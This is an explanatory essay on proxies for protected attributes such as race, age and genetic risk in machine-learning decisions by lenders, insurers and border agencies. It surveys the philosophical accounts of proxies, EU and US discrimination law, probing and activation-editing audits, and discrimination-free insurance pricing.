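# Proxies for protected attributes in learned models: when to forbid them and how to check

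## Protected attributes, proxies and learned features

In automated decision-making, a proxy is something that stands in for a fact about a person that the decision-maker may not use or has not properly established. Lenders, employers, police forces and border agencies increasingly rely on machine learning, which is software that derives its own rules from past examples and easily picks up proxies. The law forbids decision-makers to act on some of the facts that proxies stand in for, such as a borrower's race, and requires officials to get others right, such as whether an asylum seeker is a child.

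Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has prohibited lenders in the United States from discriminating against loan applicants on the basis of race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules under the Act, and the commentary in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows credit scores to use age but no other prohibited ground. A lender might therefore leave race out and score applicants on postcode, income and repayment history. But where neighbourhoods are segregated, postcode still carries a good deal of information about race.

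When a young man tells a British border officer that he is sixteen, his age is a protected attribute that is supposed to matter, because children are entitled to protections that adults are not. On 29 May 2026 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a guide to how it intends to use facial age estimation to support officers' first decisions in such cases. According to *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026), the software converts a photograph of the face into numbers and returns an estimated age.

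The lender is subject to a *ban on influence*, meaning that the attribute must not affect the decision, either directly or through a proxy. The officer's task suggests a *ban on substitution* instead, under which the attribute may decide the case, but the officer must establish it with proper evidence rather than a feature that merely correlates with it. Neither phrase is a legal term.

The same statistical inference can violate one ban but not the other. Suppose the lender ran the border software on applicants' photographs and marked down everyone who looked over seventy. American rules let a credit score include age only if older applicants do not lose points for it, so the lender would be in breach even if every estimate were correct. At the border, accuracy counts in the software's favour because the officer is trying to find out the person's age. The possible fault there is that the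 officer treats this young man as an adult because most people with faces like his are adults. A reliable birth certificate would solve that problem, but the lender's problem would remain even with a reliable record of race.

How people use an inference also matters. An auditor who guesses borrowers' races after lending decisions have been made, to compare approval rates, does not affect those decisions. Using an age estimate to refer a doubtful case for fuller assessment is different from using it to decide the case.

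### Attribute, proxy and target

S is the protected attribute. Stanford MSE 125's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* defines a protected attribute as one that decisions may not legally discriminate on, and gives race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability as the American examples. S also has to cover facts like being a child or a civilian, which the law protects by attaching rights to them. P is the proxy, which stands in for S, though scholars dispute what qualifies as one. T is the target, the outcome that developers train the system to predict.

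For the lender, T is repayment, S is race and P is the postcode. For the border software, T and S are both age, because the developers trained it to predict age, and P is the face.

Developers choose T, and that choice can bring in S before the model receives any input. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often. A perfect predictor of that T would rate them lower, however well they did the rest of the job.

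### Why deleting the attribute fails

Most researchers think that deleting the S column from the data, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", is not enough to obey a ban on influence. Other inputs, singly or jointly, already reveal S, which is known as *redundant encoding*. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) listed this among ways to discriminate and gave redlining, the practice of denying services to whole districts, as a well-known form. It also warned that months or years of online activity could reveal a person's group membership even if nobody had recognised the pattern. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) dismissed unawareness as ineffective because of redundant encoding.

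Two inputs are sometimes enough to predict a protected attribute. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method cited in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020), predicts a person's race from their surname and location. In other cases, each input is almost useless on its own. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visiting pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. An advertiser can infer almost nothing about a user's gender from one such visit, but can infer a lot from a whole browsing history.

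Features that each reveal little about group membership can together reveal a lot. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and the group averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The best guess of someone's group from this feature alone is right 52% of the time. With *n* independent features of the same kind, the best guess is right with probability Φ(0.05√*n*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *z*. That comes to 69% for a hundred features and 94% for a thousand. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy usually rises more slowly, but a modern data set can easily contain thousands of features.

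A model trained without S may still reconstruct it, because doing so can improve its predictions. Let X stand for all the inputs other than S, and let *f*(X, S) be the model that a lender would get with the S column included. If some function *g* recovers S from X, then *f*(X, *g*(X)) gives the same answers without the column. Training searches for the function of X that best predicts T, so where S helps to predict T, the search tends to end near *f*(X, *g*(X)), even if nobody intends it. *Classification* illustrates this with a fictitious start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA carries information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so the classifier ends up using ancestry even though the data has no ancestry field. Removing a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

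The argument applies only if X reveals S and S helps to predict T. If either condition fails, deleting S may be enough to keep it out. *Classification* acknowledges that a small set of features, hand-picked to be roughly independent, may contain no good encoding of S. It adds that deleting S can still be a mistake, since the right medication sometimes depends on race when race correlates with an underlying cause.

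An auditor can measure how far the first condition holds. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) train a second classifier to predict S from the remaining inputs and compute its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. This measures what the data reveal about S, but doesn't show whether the lender's own model uses that information. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) calls the first a proxy's capacity and the second its use. For example, postcodes may be a good guide to race in a given city while a particular credit model ignores them.

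### What a neural network learns

With a simple scoring formula, an auditor can read off the weight on each input. This is much harder with a neural network, which passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple, fixed nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting numbers are called *activations*, and the final layer turns the last set of them into a decision.

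Training usually begins with random weights. The training software compares the network's output with the known T for some past cases, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes and repeats this many times. The numbers in the middle layers come to represent whatever helped reduce the error, without any engineer deciding what that should be. Such an internal quantity is called a *learned feature*. A rule that lists forbidden input columns does not cover learned features, because they are not input columns.

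The activations of a layer with a thousand units are a list of a thousand numbers, or a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A learned feature often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In a classic example from language models, the step from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so that step serves as a direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many such cases, along with exceptions. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

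Learned features also may not match the categories of the person looking for them. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. When researchers used simple weighted sums of the network's activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone, they were right only 62–75% of the time. When they predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Someone searching a credit model for race using census categories could similarly miss a feature that the model encodes differently.

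### Presence and use

A network's activations can carry information about S that has no effect on the output, just as a loan officer who meets an applicant in person will usually have some idea of her race but may ignore it. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the presence of S with its use, and they define each. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations at some layer for the input *x*. S is linearly present at that layer if some weighted sum of the numbers in *h*(*x*) predicts S well enough across a specified population. The network uses S if a specified change to the S part of *h*(*x*) produces the corresponding change in the output.

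A *probe* tests whether a model's activations contain information about S. An auditor records the activations for many people whose S is known, then trains a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, to predict S from those activations. Alain and Bengio describe the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

That paper also gives a reason for caution in interpreting a successful probe. Layers never add information about the input; they only rearrange or lose it. A photograph of the savannah already determines whether there is a lion in it, and the network makes that answer easy to read. So if a lender's inputs redundantly encode race, the activations are likely to contain some trace of race, whether or not the network relies on it. A more elaborate probe may also infer features that the network itself does not use, as *Representation Engineering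 for Large-Language Models* (2025) points out. Even a simple and accurate probe does not establish whether the attribute is one of the main axes of the representation or accounts for a small share of its variation, according to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026).

In a *paired-input test*, the auditor checks whether a model uses a cue for S without examining the model's internals. The auditor runs the model on two inputs that differ only in that cue, such as the first name on an application, and compares the decisions. If the decisions differ, the cue caused the difference.

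The paired test gives better evidence than a comparison of real applicants. People from two postcodes also differ in income and much else, so the gap between their scores has many causes. In Tschantz's notation, the comparison estimates Pr(*Ŷ* | P = *p*), where *Ŷ* is the model's output, while the paired test estimates Pr(*Ŷ* | do(P = *p*)), the output when the auditor sets P by hand and leaves the other inputs alone. Redundant encoding weakens this test too, because an auditor who changes the name leaves many fainter clues in place. Two identical decisions therefore do not show that the model uses no proxies.

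*Activation editing* tests whether a model uses information associated with S by changing the model's activations while it runs. For example, the auditor can remove the part that lies along a direction associated with S, or replace it with the corresponding part from another person's input, and then let the remaining layers finish. If the decision changes, that part of the activations affected it.

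The direction often comes from a probe, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used such directions to intervene as well as to measure. An edit can mislead too, because if the directions for race and income overlap, removing the one for race also disturbs the one for income. Any such finding holds for one model, one layer, one definition of the feature and one population, so a lender that retrains its model has to test again.

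Whether a model breaks a ban on influence therefore depends on whether it uses the protected attribute. Finding that the model represents the attribute is a reason to look further. Tests for presence and use help little with a ban on substitution. Age-estimation software is meant to represent age and base its output on it, so a probe or an edit confirming that it does so would not reveal a fault. Whether the officer broke the rule depends on what other evidence the officer had and how much weight the estimate carried.

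### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of S, whether openly or through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that falls more heavily on one protected group without adequate justification.

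A learned proxy fits the first definition badly, because the lender never gave the model anyone's race and no one decided that the model should reconstruct it. Until April 2026, a borrower could fall back on the second definition, because the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an "effects test". The CFPB then removed that test, reasoning that the Act's text does not mention effects. Its new commentary covers neutral criteria only where they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. A network that infers race from many weak correlates, without anyone intending it to, does not obviously meet that description. Many opponents of the change told the CFPB that disparate-impact claims were becoming more important as lenders adopted artificial intelligence.

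The change leaves in place disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and comparable state laws (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026), so mortgage lenders still have to account for them. It also may not last, because the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

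## A postcode and a patient support group: what makes something a proxy

The lending rule the CFPB adopted in April 2026 applies to neutral criteria that function as proxies, but lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what a proxy is. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman tests the leading accounts on two examples.

In one case, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. The insurer's algorithm receives no genetic test results, but one of its inputs is whether the applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In another, a bank is not allowed to consider race. Its algorithm learned from records without racial labels and uses postcodes to predict repayment. As a result, Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately lose access to loans.

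The insurer's legal position is partly hypothetical, because Hellman cites the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which binds health insurers and employers, not life insurers. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) note in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that the rules for life insurers differ from state to state.

Hellman thinks it plausible to call both features proxies, yet none of the three accounts, as she states them, covers both.

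| Account | Is the support group a proxy for genetic risk? | Is the postcode a proxy for race? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical: P predicts T only because P correlates with S | Yes | No |
| Historical: past discrimination explains whom P picks out | No | Yes |
| Intentional: someone chose P because of its link with S | No | No |

### Predicting through the protected attribute

The crudest statistical approach is to call a feature a proxy if it correlates strongly with S. Some compliance departments work roughly this way. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), institutions look for variables highly correlated with a prohibited ground, and often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. But there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", as Tschantz puts it, and label many features as proxies. A correlation also doesn't show why a feature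 is useful to the model.

Prince and Schwarcz, two American law professors, base their definition on that last question. In their original version of the Facebook example, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. A life insurer's algorithm charges members more. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, and if the insurer added each applicant's genetic predisposition to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk.

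The surcharge presumably also falls more heavily on African Americans, but Prince and Schwarcz regard this disparity as a side effect of a rule that predicts claims for another reason, and do not call membership a proxy for race. Membership would predict claims just as well if the insurer added race to the model, assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial gap in life expectancy.

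Hellman argues that this account fails for the bank. A postcode also carries information about wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment to a significant degree in a model that controlled for race. However, she attributes to Prince and Schwarcz the condition that P predicts T *only* through S, while they require only that the usefulness of a practice come "at least in part" from its disparate impact. If adding race to the bank's model would weaken the postcode's predictive power without eliminating it, the postcode fails Hellman's version of the condition but may well meet theirs. Her counterexample therefore doesn't refute the weaker version, but that version sets no threshold, so a feature that owed even a tiny share of its predictive power to race would count as a proxy.

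Whether something is a proxy on this account also depends on what other data the model has. Prince and Schwarcz describe three cases:

- **Causal.** S itself brings about the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is their example, and visits to a support group's website could stand in for it.
- **Opaque.** S predicts the outcome through something that nobody can yet measure well. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers have had little direct data on care.
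- **Indirect.** S predicts the outcome through something measurable that the developers left out. A model for a job that suits tall people might lack applicants' heights and infer their sex from their Netflix viewing.

Adding data on height would end the indirect kind of proxy discrimination. Data from devices that record sudden braking might eventually end the opaque kind, but no extra data would end the causal kind. Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination by AI virtually inevitable in the causal and opaque cases, because when a developer removes one proxy, the training process finds another.

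If race predicts repayment only because it correlates with income and wealth, the postcode the bank uses is at most an indirect proxy for race. On this account, the bank could fix the problem by giving the model accurate figures for income and wealth, even if it kept using postcodes and still refused Black borrowers more often.

In Tschantz's classification, Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by *capacity-induced use*, where the model uses P because P carries information about S. People sometimes mean *substitution* instead, where the model uses P because it cannot use S. The first can occur without the second. Some training methods give weight to every feature that helps, so they would use both race and postcode if they had both. The postcode would then not be a substitute for race, even if it were useful only because it carried information about race.

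### A history of discrimination

In *The Hard Proxy Problem*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) asks what would make a decision based on postcodes a decision about race. The paper's subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", uses "intentional" first in its ordinary sense of deliberate, then in the philosophical sense that describes thoughts and symbols that are about something. Johnson holds that a feature can be about a protected group even if nobody deliberately chose it for that reason.

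On this account, which Hellman quotes, P is a proxy for S when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with "acts of discrimination" against people with S. The bank's postcodes fit this account well, since discrimination helped determine where people live and how much money they have.

P can be a proxy for S even if the two don't correlate today, and Johnson calls the usual focus on correlation a "red herring". Suppose that banks once refused to lend in a Black district, its houses decayed, and most Black residents eventually left. A lender that now marks down the district because of its low house prices might still be using a proxy for race, even though the applicants it turns away are mostly white. This is hard to accept if a ban on influence exists only to protect current applicants, but easier if the ban also exists to stop lenders from perpetuating past discrimination.

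The support group does not fit an explanation based on past discrimination. Hellman points out that people with a genetic disease, and their families and friends, would seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

The accounts disagree more sharply about the BRCA group. If African Americans have had less access to genetic testing because of discrimination in medicine, that history helps explain why the group exists and who joined it. Membership could then be a proxy for race on Johnson's account, although Prince and Schwarcz say it probably is not.

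Johnson also allows for a second case, where the algorithm explicitly represents the protected attribute and uses it. That is ordinary discrimination, whatever the history of the inputs. Suppose the insurer's network combined group membership with shopping and search records into an internal estimate of genetic risk, and activation editing showed that this estimate changed the price. Johnson could then object to the network without tracing the support group to any past injustice. The theory would still have trouble with a network that used membership as an input without forming such an estimate.

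### Choosing a criterion for its effect

The intentional account comes from American constitutional law. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. Legislators could foresee that this would hurt women's job prospects, but in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that it would be intentional sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted the preference at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its adverse effects on women.

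Neither the insurer nor the bank chose its feature to reach people with S, so neither uses a proxy in this sense. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, calls the intent doctrines "essentially useless" for algorithms because statistical optimisation has no intent.

The people who run the algorithm do have intentions, and these can change. The insurer's staff might notice that members of the support group pay more, work out why, and leave the model as it is. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that knowingly continuing to use a discriminatory algorithm could make the discrimination intentional. Under *Feeney*, the insurer can readily reply that it kept the model for its accuracy and in spite of the effect.

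### Treating the proxy as the attribute

Hellman observes that all three accounts are about explanation. They differ over whether the explanation must be a correlation, a history or someone's intention. Each matches a way people use the word "proxy", and she sees no way to choose between them as descriptions. Tschantz had also concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns and has no single clear definition.

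Hellman therefore proposes to define a proxy by how we should treat decisions based on it. P is a *normative proxy* for S if we should treat a decision based on P as if the decision-maker had based it on S. Such a decision has to meet the same demanding standard of justification as one openly based on S, and a few decisions will meet it.

Hellman argues that we need to know what discrimination is before we can know when P deserves that treatment. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring but unconsciously rates Jamal, who is Black, below Jane, who is white. He has not discriminated by race if discrimination depends on the reasons he himself acts on, but he has if it depends on what caused his decision. People who take the first view can recognise only deliberately chosen proxies, so they will find almost none in machine learning. Under the second view, all three accounts remain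 possible.

We also need to know why the law protects S, and Hellman answers that treating people differently because of race or sex is especially likely to demean them. She combines this with the causal view of discrimination. For her, then, P is a normative proxy if S helps cause the decision through P and if excluding people for P expresses much the same thing as excluding them for S.

Hellman applies this to three cases. A hiring system that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a normative proxy for sex, because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. A university does not use a normative proxy for race when it favours applicants whose parents did not go to college, even if it does so to admit more Black and Latino students. She places the bank's postcode between these two, as a plausible normative proxy, because people associate refusing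 loans by district with race. Johnson's account instead depends on the history itself.

Hellman does not return to the support group, and her view of why traits are protected does not clearly settle the case, since a surcharge on members need not express contempt for them. The aims that Prince and Schwarcz find behind laws of this kind give clearer answers. They include sharing risk across society and not deterring socially valuable behaviour. If lawmakers protect genetic information so that people are not afraid to get tested, a surcharge on seeking support does similar damage and should be treated the same way. If they want everyone to share the cost of bad genetic luck, the surcharge directly defeats that aim.

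Hellman's expressive test is harder to apply to learned features. Many people know what Wellesley is, but nobody recognises a weighted sum of a thousand browsing habits, so it is unclear what a bank expresses by refusing people who score highly on it. Johnson's second kind of case fits learned features better, because it depends only on whether the model represents race and uses it.

The two philosophers also disagree about method. Johnson offers a theory of what proxies are and tests it partly on whether examples feel "morally dubious". Hellman suspects that this test picks out the cases where we should treat P as S, which would make Johnson's theory normative after all. Johnson describes moral unease as a fallible guide to a real connection. That seems a reasonable defence, since a doctor can use pain to find an injury without defining injuries as pain. But it gives us no way to choose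 between the accounts when people's unease differs, and Johnson's theory conflicts with a common reaction to the support group.

Hellman's proposal explains why the argument over postcodes persists, but it cannot settle it, because two people who disagree about why the law protects race will still disagree about the bank's use of postcodes.

She adds that the answer varies with context. A club member may appoint another member to vote for her, and the two need not be correlated. If the club's president picked the stand-in, that person would not be a true proxy, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice. The border officer's use of age estimates needs a different test, based on the purpose of the age rule and the evidence it requires.

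### When the proxy is part of the attribute

All of this assumes that P and S are separate. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose work Hellman discusses, doubts that assumption for race. On Hu's "thick constructivist" view, some of the correlations an algorithm finds are among the social facts that make up the category "Black". If living in a segregated and underfunded district is part of what it means socially to be Black, a bank that marks down applicants from that district is acting on race itself.

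This would undermine the statistical test. To find out whether postcode predicts repayment after controlling for race, an analyst has to treat race and postcode as separate variables. On Hu's view, people of the same recorded race who live in different postcodes may still differ in part of what race is. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* makes the related point that each of the many proposed definitions of a racial proxy rests on an assumption about how race and the proxy are related.

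Hellman thinks her proposal makes the dispute less important. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, we can argue about whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it, but if it is at least a normative proxy, the employer has to meet the same standard either way. She concedes that this will not settle every case, because some features that Hu would count as part of race may not be normative proxies. The postcode could be one of them, since Hellman finds it a close case.

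The argument is weak in the insurer's case, because joining a Facebook group is not part of a person's DNA. But lawmakers can define a protected attribute as broadly as they like. According to Prince and Schwarcz, GINA covers both genetic test results and several obvious proxies for them. A health insurer that used one of the listed proxies would break the law whichever theory is right.

### Direct discrimination without intent in Europe

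*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) treats accidental discrimination by proxy as indirect discrimination, as lawyers in Europe usually do. The classification matters because a company can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, but can hardly ever justify direct discrimination.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) argues that some learned proxies amount to direct discrimination, which does not require intent under EU or UK law. A criterion can be inherently discriminatory if it has an "inextricable link" with a protected characteristic, and in *Dekker* the EU's Court of Justice found such a link between pregnancy and sex. A claimant would have to show both that link and that the criterion significantly influenced the worse treatment, though it need not have been the main cause.

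UK courts require an "exact correspondence" between the disadvantaged group and the protected group. Everyone at a disadvantage must belong to the protected group, but the rule need not disadvantage the whole group. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave free swimming to people over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men lost out because of the difference, so the rule discriminated directly, even though men over 65 also swam free.

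The Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. In *WABE* it said that a workplace ban on conspicuous, large signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was liable to be direct discrimination, because some religions require such signs. People also wear large political signs, so wearing one did not correspond exactly to having a religion. But in *Jyske Finans* the court refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

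The bank's postcode would very probably fail these tests, because people of several ethnic groups share a postcode. Membership of the support group has the same weakness if relatives and friends can join. Lenders and insurers could still face claims of indirect discrimination where the relevant law protects the attribute.

A combination of features can be more closely linked to a protected attribute than any one of them alone. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, but a former pupil above a certain age must be a man. A neural network could combine many more inputs in this way. No one knows how complex a combination the courts would accept as a proxy, or how they would decide whether an applicant would have matched it but for her sex.

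### Intent and effects in the United States

American law has moved towards the intentional account. On 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies anti-discrimination guidance for organisations that receive federal money. It gave "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting as examples of neutral criteria that can function as proxies. Bondi wrote that such criteria break federal law if an organisation designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". The CFPB's new commentary on lending uses very similar words.

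Bondi's guidance goes further than *Feeney* in one respect. Hellman reads the case law as requiring an intention to select for S, but as unclear on whether that intention is enough to create a proxy. Under the guidance it is enough, so a university that favours first-generation students in order to admit more Black applicants would be at risk.

Nobody at the bank intended to use race, so its rejected applicants would need a disparate-impact claim, which is based on effects. The federal government has been withdrawing its support for such claims. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In January 2026, the housing department proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. The CFPB removed the effects test for lending that April.

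But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, still expressly allows disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs can bring them without an agency's help. Courts have also heard such claims about algorithms under the Fair Housing Act. In 2023 a federal court in Illinois allowed one to proceed against State Farm over software for processing home insurance claims. For life insurance, however, as Prince and Schwarcz explain, state insurance laws generally do not recognise disparate impact, so members of the support group would usually have to find a specific ban on using genetic information and argue that it covers proxies.

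Those who can sue over effects generally have to identify the practice that caused the disparity, and Swisher points out that a model with a hundred interacting features may have no single cause to identify. He proposes presuming discrimination whenever a system's outputs carry more than a set amount of information about S. Plaintiffs would then not have to find the cause, but the test measures only the outcome, not how the model produced it. A lender whose approval rates differed by race purely because of applicants' incomes could exceed the limit without using a proxy, on Prince and Schwarcz's account.

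Plaintiffs may also lack the data. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2026 it refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, accepting the company's argument that its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. The court left open whether he could obtain the underlying records. Law firms now advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged.

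## Pricing loans and insurance without race: formal and causal tests

Suppose a customer costs an insurer 100 + 20P + 50S on average. P is 1 for people who live in area 1 and 0 for people who live in area 0. S is 1 for members of a protected racial group and 0 for everyone else. Half of the customers live in each area, and the group makes up 80% of customers in area 1 and 20% in area 0. The insurer is not allowed to price on race, so it deletes the S column and fits a model of cost using P alone.

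That model predicts the average cost in each area, which is 100 + 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 160 in area 1 and 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 110 in area 0. Living in area 1 adds only 20 to anyone's expected cost, but the prices differ by 50. The other 30 arises because P acts as a proxy for S. The group's share is 60 percentage points higher in area 1, which adds 0.6 × 50 = 30 to the price there.

The insurer can remove the 30 by putting S back into the data. When it fits a model to both P and S, it recovers the weights of 20 for P and 50 for S. It then prices every customer using the average S, which is 0.5, instead of their own. The price becomes 100 + 20P + 25, or 145 in area 1 and 125 in area 0. The gap is now 20, and the average price is still 135.

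| Price | Area 1, in the group | Area 1, not in the group | Area 0, in the group | Area 0, not in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using P and S | 170 | 120 | 150 | 100 |
| Blind to S | 160 | 160 | 110 | 110 |
| S averaged out | 145 | 145 | 125 | 125 |

### Averaging the attribute out

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a way to keep contentious variables such as postcodes and credit scores in a model while removing their proxy effects. They illustrated it with data from an American system that profiles unemployed workers. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) describe this procedure as essentially the same as their own remedy for insurers, and supply the probability theory behind it.

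Let μ(*x*, *s*) be the expected cost of a customer with ordinary inputs *x* and protected attribute *s*. The two prices that leave out the customer's own S are both averages of μ, with different weights:

- Blind price: Σₛ μ(*x*, *s*) × Pr(S = *s* | X = *x*)
- Averaged price: Σₛ μ(*x*, *s*) × Pr(S = *s*)

The blind price weights each value of S by how common it is among people with the same inputs, so it contains a guess at the customer's S. The averaged price uses the same weights for everyone. Population shares are the natural choice of weights, but *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) allows others. In *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, Zhu (2024) calls this kind of rule "mistaken identity" because it makes the decision-maker act as if everyone had the same blended identity. In Zhu's economic model, such a rule benefits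 the disadvantaged group in every unfair equilibrium.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with made-up health insurance figures in which women claim more often than men and 85% of smokers are women. If the insurer drops gender, it predicts 0.229 claims per smoker. Averaging gender out lowers this to 0.200 and raises the figure for non-smokers from 0.176 to 0.184. They also simulated 100,000 policies, in which most smokers were again women, and trained neural networks on them. When trained without the gender column, the network for childbirth costs predicted higher costs for smokers.

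The correction can raise the price for people with the suspect feature. If most smokers are men, and men claim less than women, the blind price understates the cost of smoking, so averaging over sex raises smokers' premiums.

*Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (City, University of London, 2023) reports that standard models applied to a portfolio of real motor insurance policies would overcharge young members of one ethnic minority, compared with prices that ethnicity did not affect directly or indirectly.

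Averaging does not equalise what groups pay. In the opening example, members of the group still pay 141 on average and everyone else pays 129, because more members live in the more expensive area. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give an example in which a price free of proxy discrimination fails all three of the most popular tests of group fairness. One would expect this if a ban on influence and a demand for equal outcomes are different rules, though Lindholm and colleagues found it puzzling.

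Averaging at population shares can also get total revenue wrong, unless the effects of X and S add up, as they do in the opening example. In the smoking example they don't, and the averaged prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. The insurer can fix this by weighting women at 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%.

Competition is a harder problem. At the averaged prices, customers in area 0 pay 125 and cost 110 to insure, while customers in area 1 pay 145 and cost 160. A rival with blind prices could attract the first group and leave this insurer with the second. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge this risk of adverse selection. The risk is a reason to impose the method on every insurer at once. Prince and Schwarcz include a legal requirement of this kind among their possible remedies, under which firms would have to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect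 variables.

### Why the insurer has to collect race

The insurer must know who belongs to the group (S) to estimate the weight of 50. Once the model is fitted, it can quote a price to a new customer without asking about S. But somebody has to collect S for a large sample of past customers, which is awkward under a law meant to keep race out of pricing.

Lindholm and colleagues think collecting data on the protected attribute, S, may be feasible for gender. Many customers would find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive and irrelevant, and some would answer untruthfully. Collecting such data might also face a legal challenge. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) instead uses privatised values of S in place of customers' true answers.

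American lenders often estimate race from surname and location instead, which is a problem when location is the suspected proxy. Suppose the insurer in the example estimated S from the area alone, giving everyone in area 1 a value of 0.8 and everyone in area 0 a value of 0.2. The estimate would depend only on P, so no regression could separate the area's 20 from the group's 50. Surnames add some independent information, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

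Even perfect records of S may not be enough to average it out of a price. Lindholm and colleagues describe an insurer that knows which customers attended a girls' college. To average gender out, it needs the expected cost of a man who attended one, and there are no such men. It can drop the education data or assume, without being able to check, that gender has the same effect at every college. A model with thousands of inputs is likely to have the same problem. The more completely the inputs reveal race, the fewer people share those inputs but differ in race, and the more the correction depends on extrapolation.

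### Finding a proxy inside a program

Averaging is a way to build a model, but an auditor needs a way to test a finished one. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) offers a test that examines the model's internals.

Their reason for looking inside is a comparison of two imaginary banks. One approves loans using a selection of postcodes that has nothing to do with race. The other approves people from white postcodes, then hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. At neither bank does approval correlate with race, but only the second has a calculation inside its program that picks out applicants by race. The test looks for such calculations in six steps:

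1. Split the program into an intermediate computation, which produces some value *u*, and the rest, which turns *u* and the original inputs into a decision.
2. Measure the association between *u* and S as 1 − [H(*u* | S) + H(S | *u*)] / H(*u*, S), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other.
3. Measure the influence of *u*. Take two people at random, give the first person the second person's *u*, leave the first person's other inputs alone, and record how often the decision changes.
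4. Choose a threshold for each measure. The program has *proxy use* if some split reaches both.
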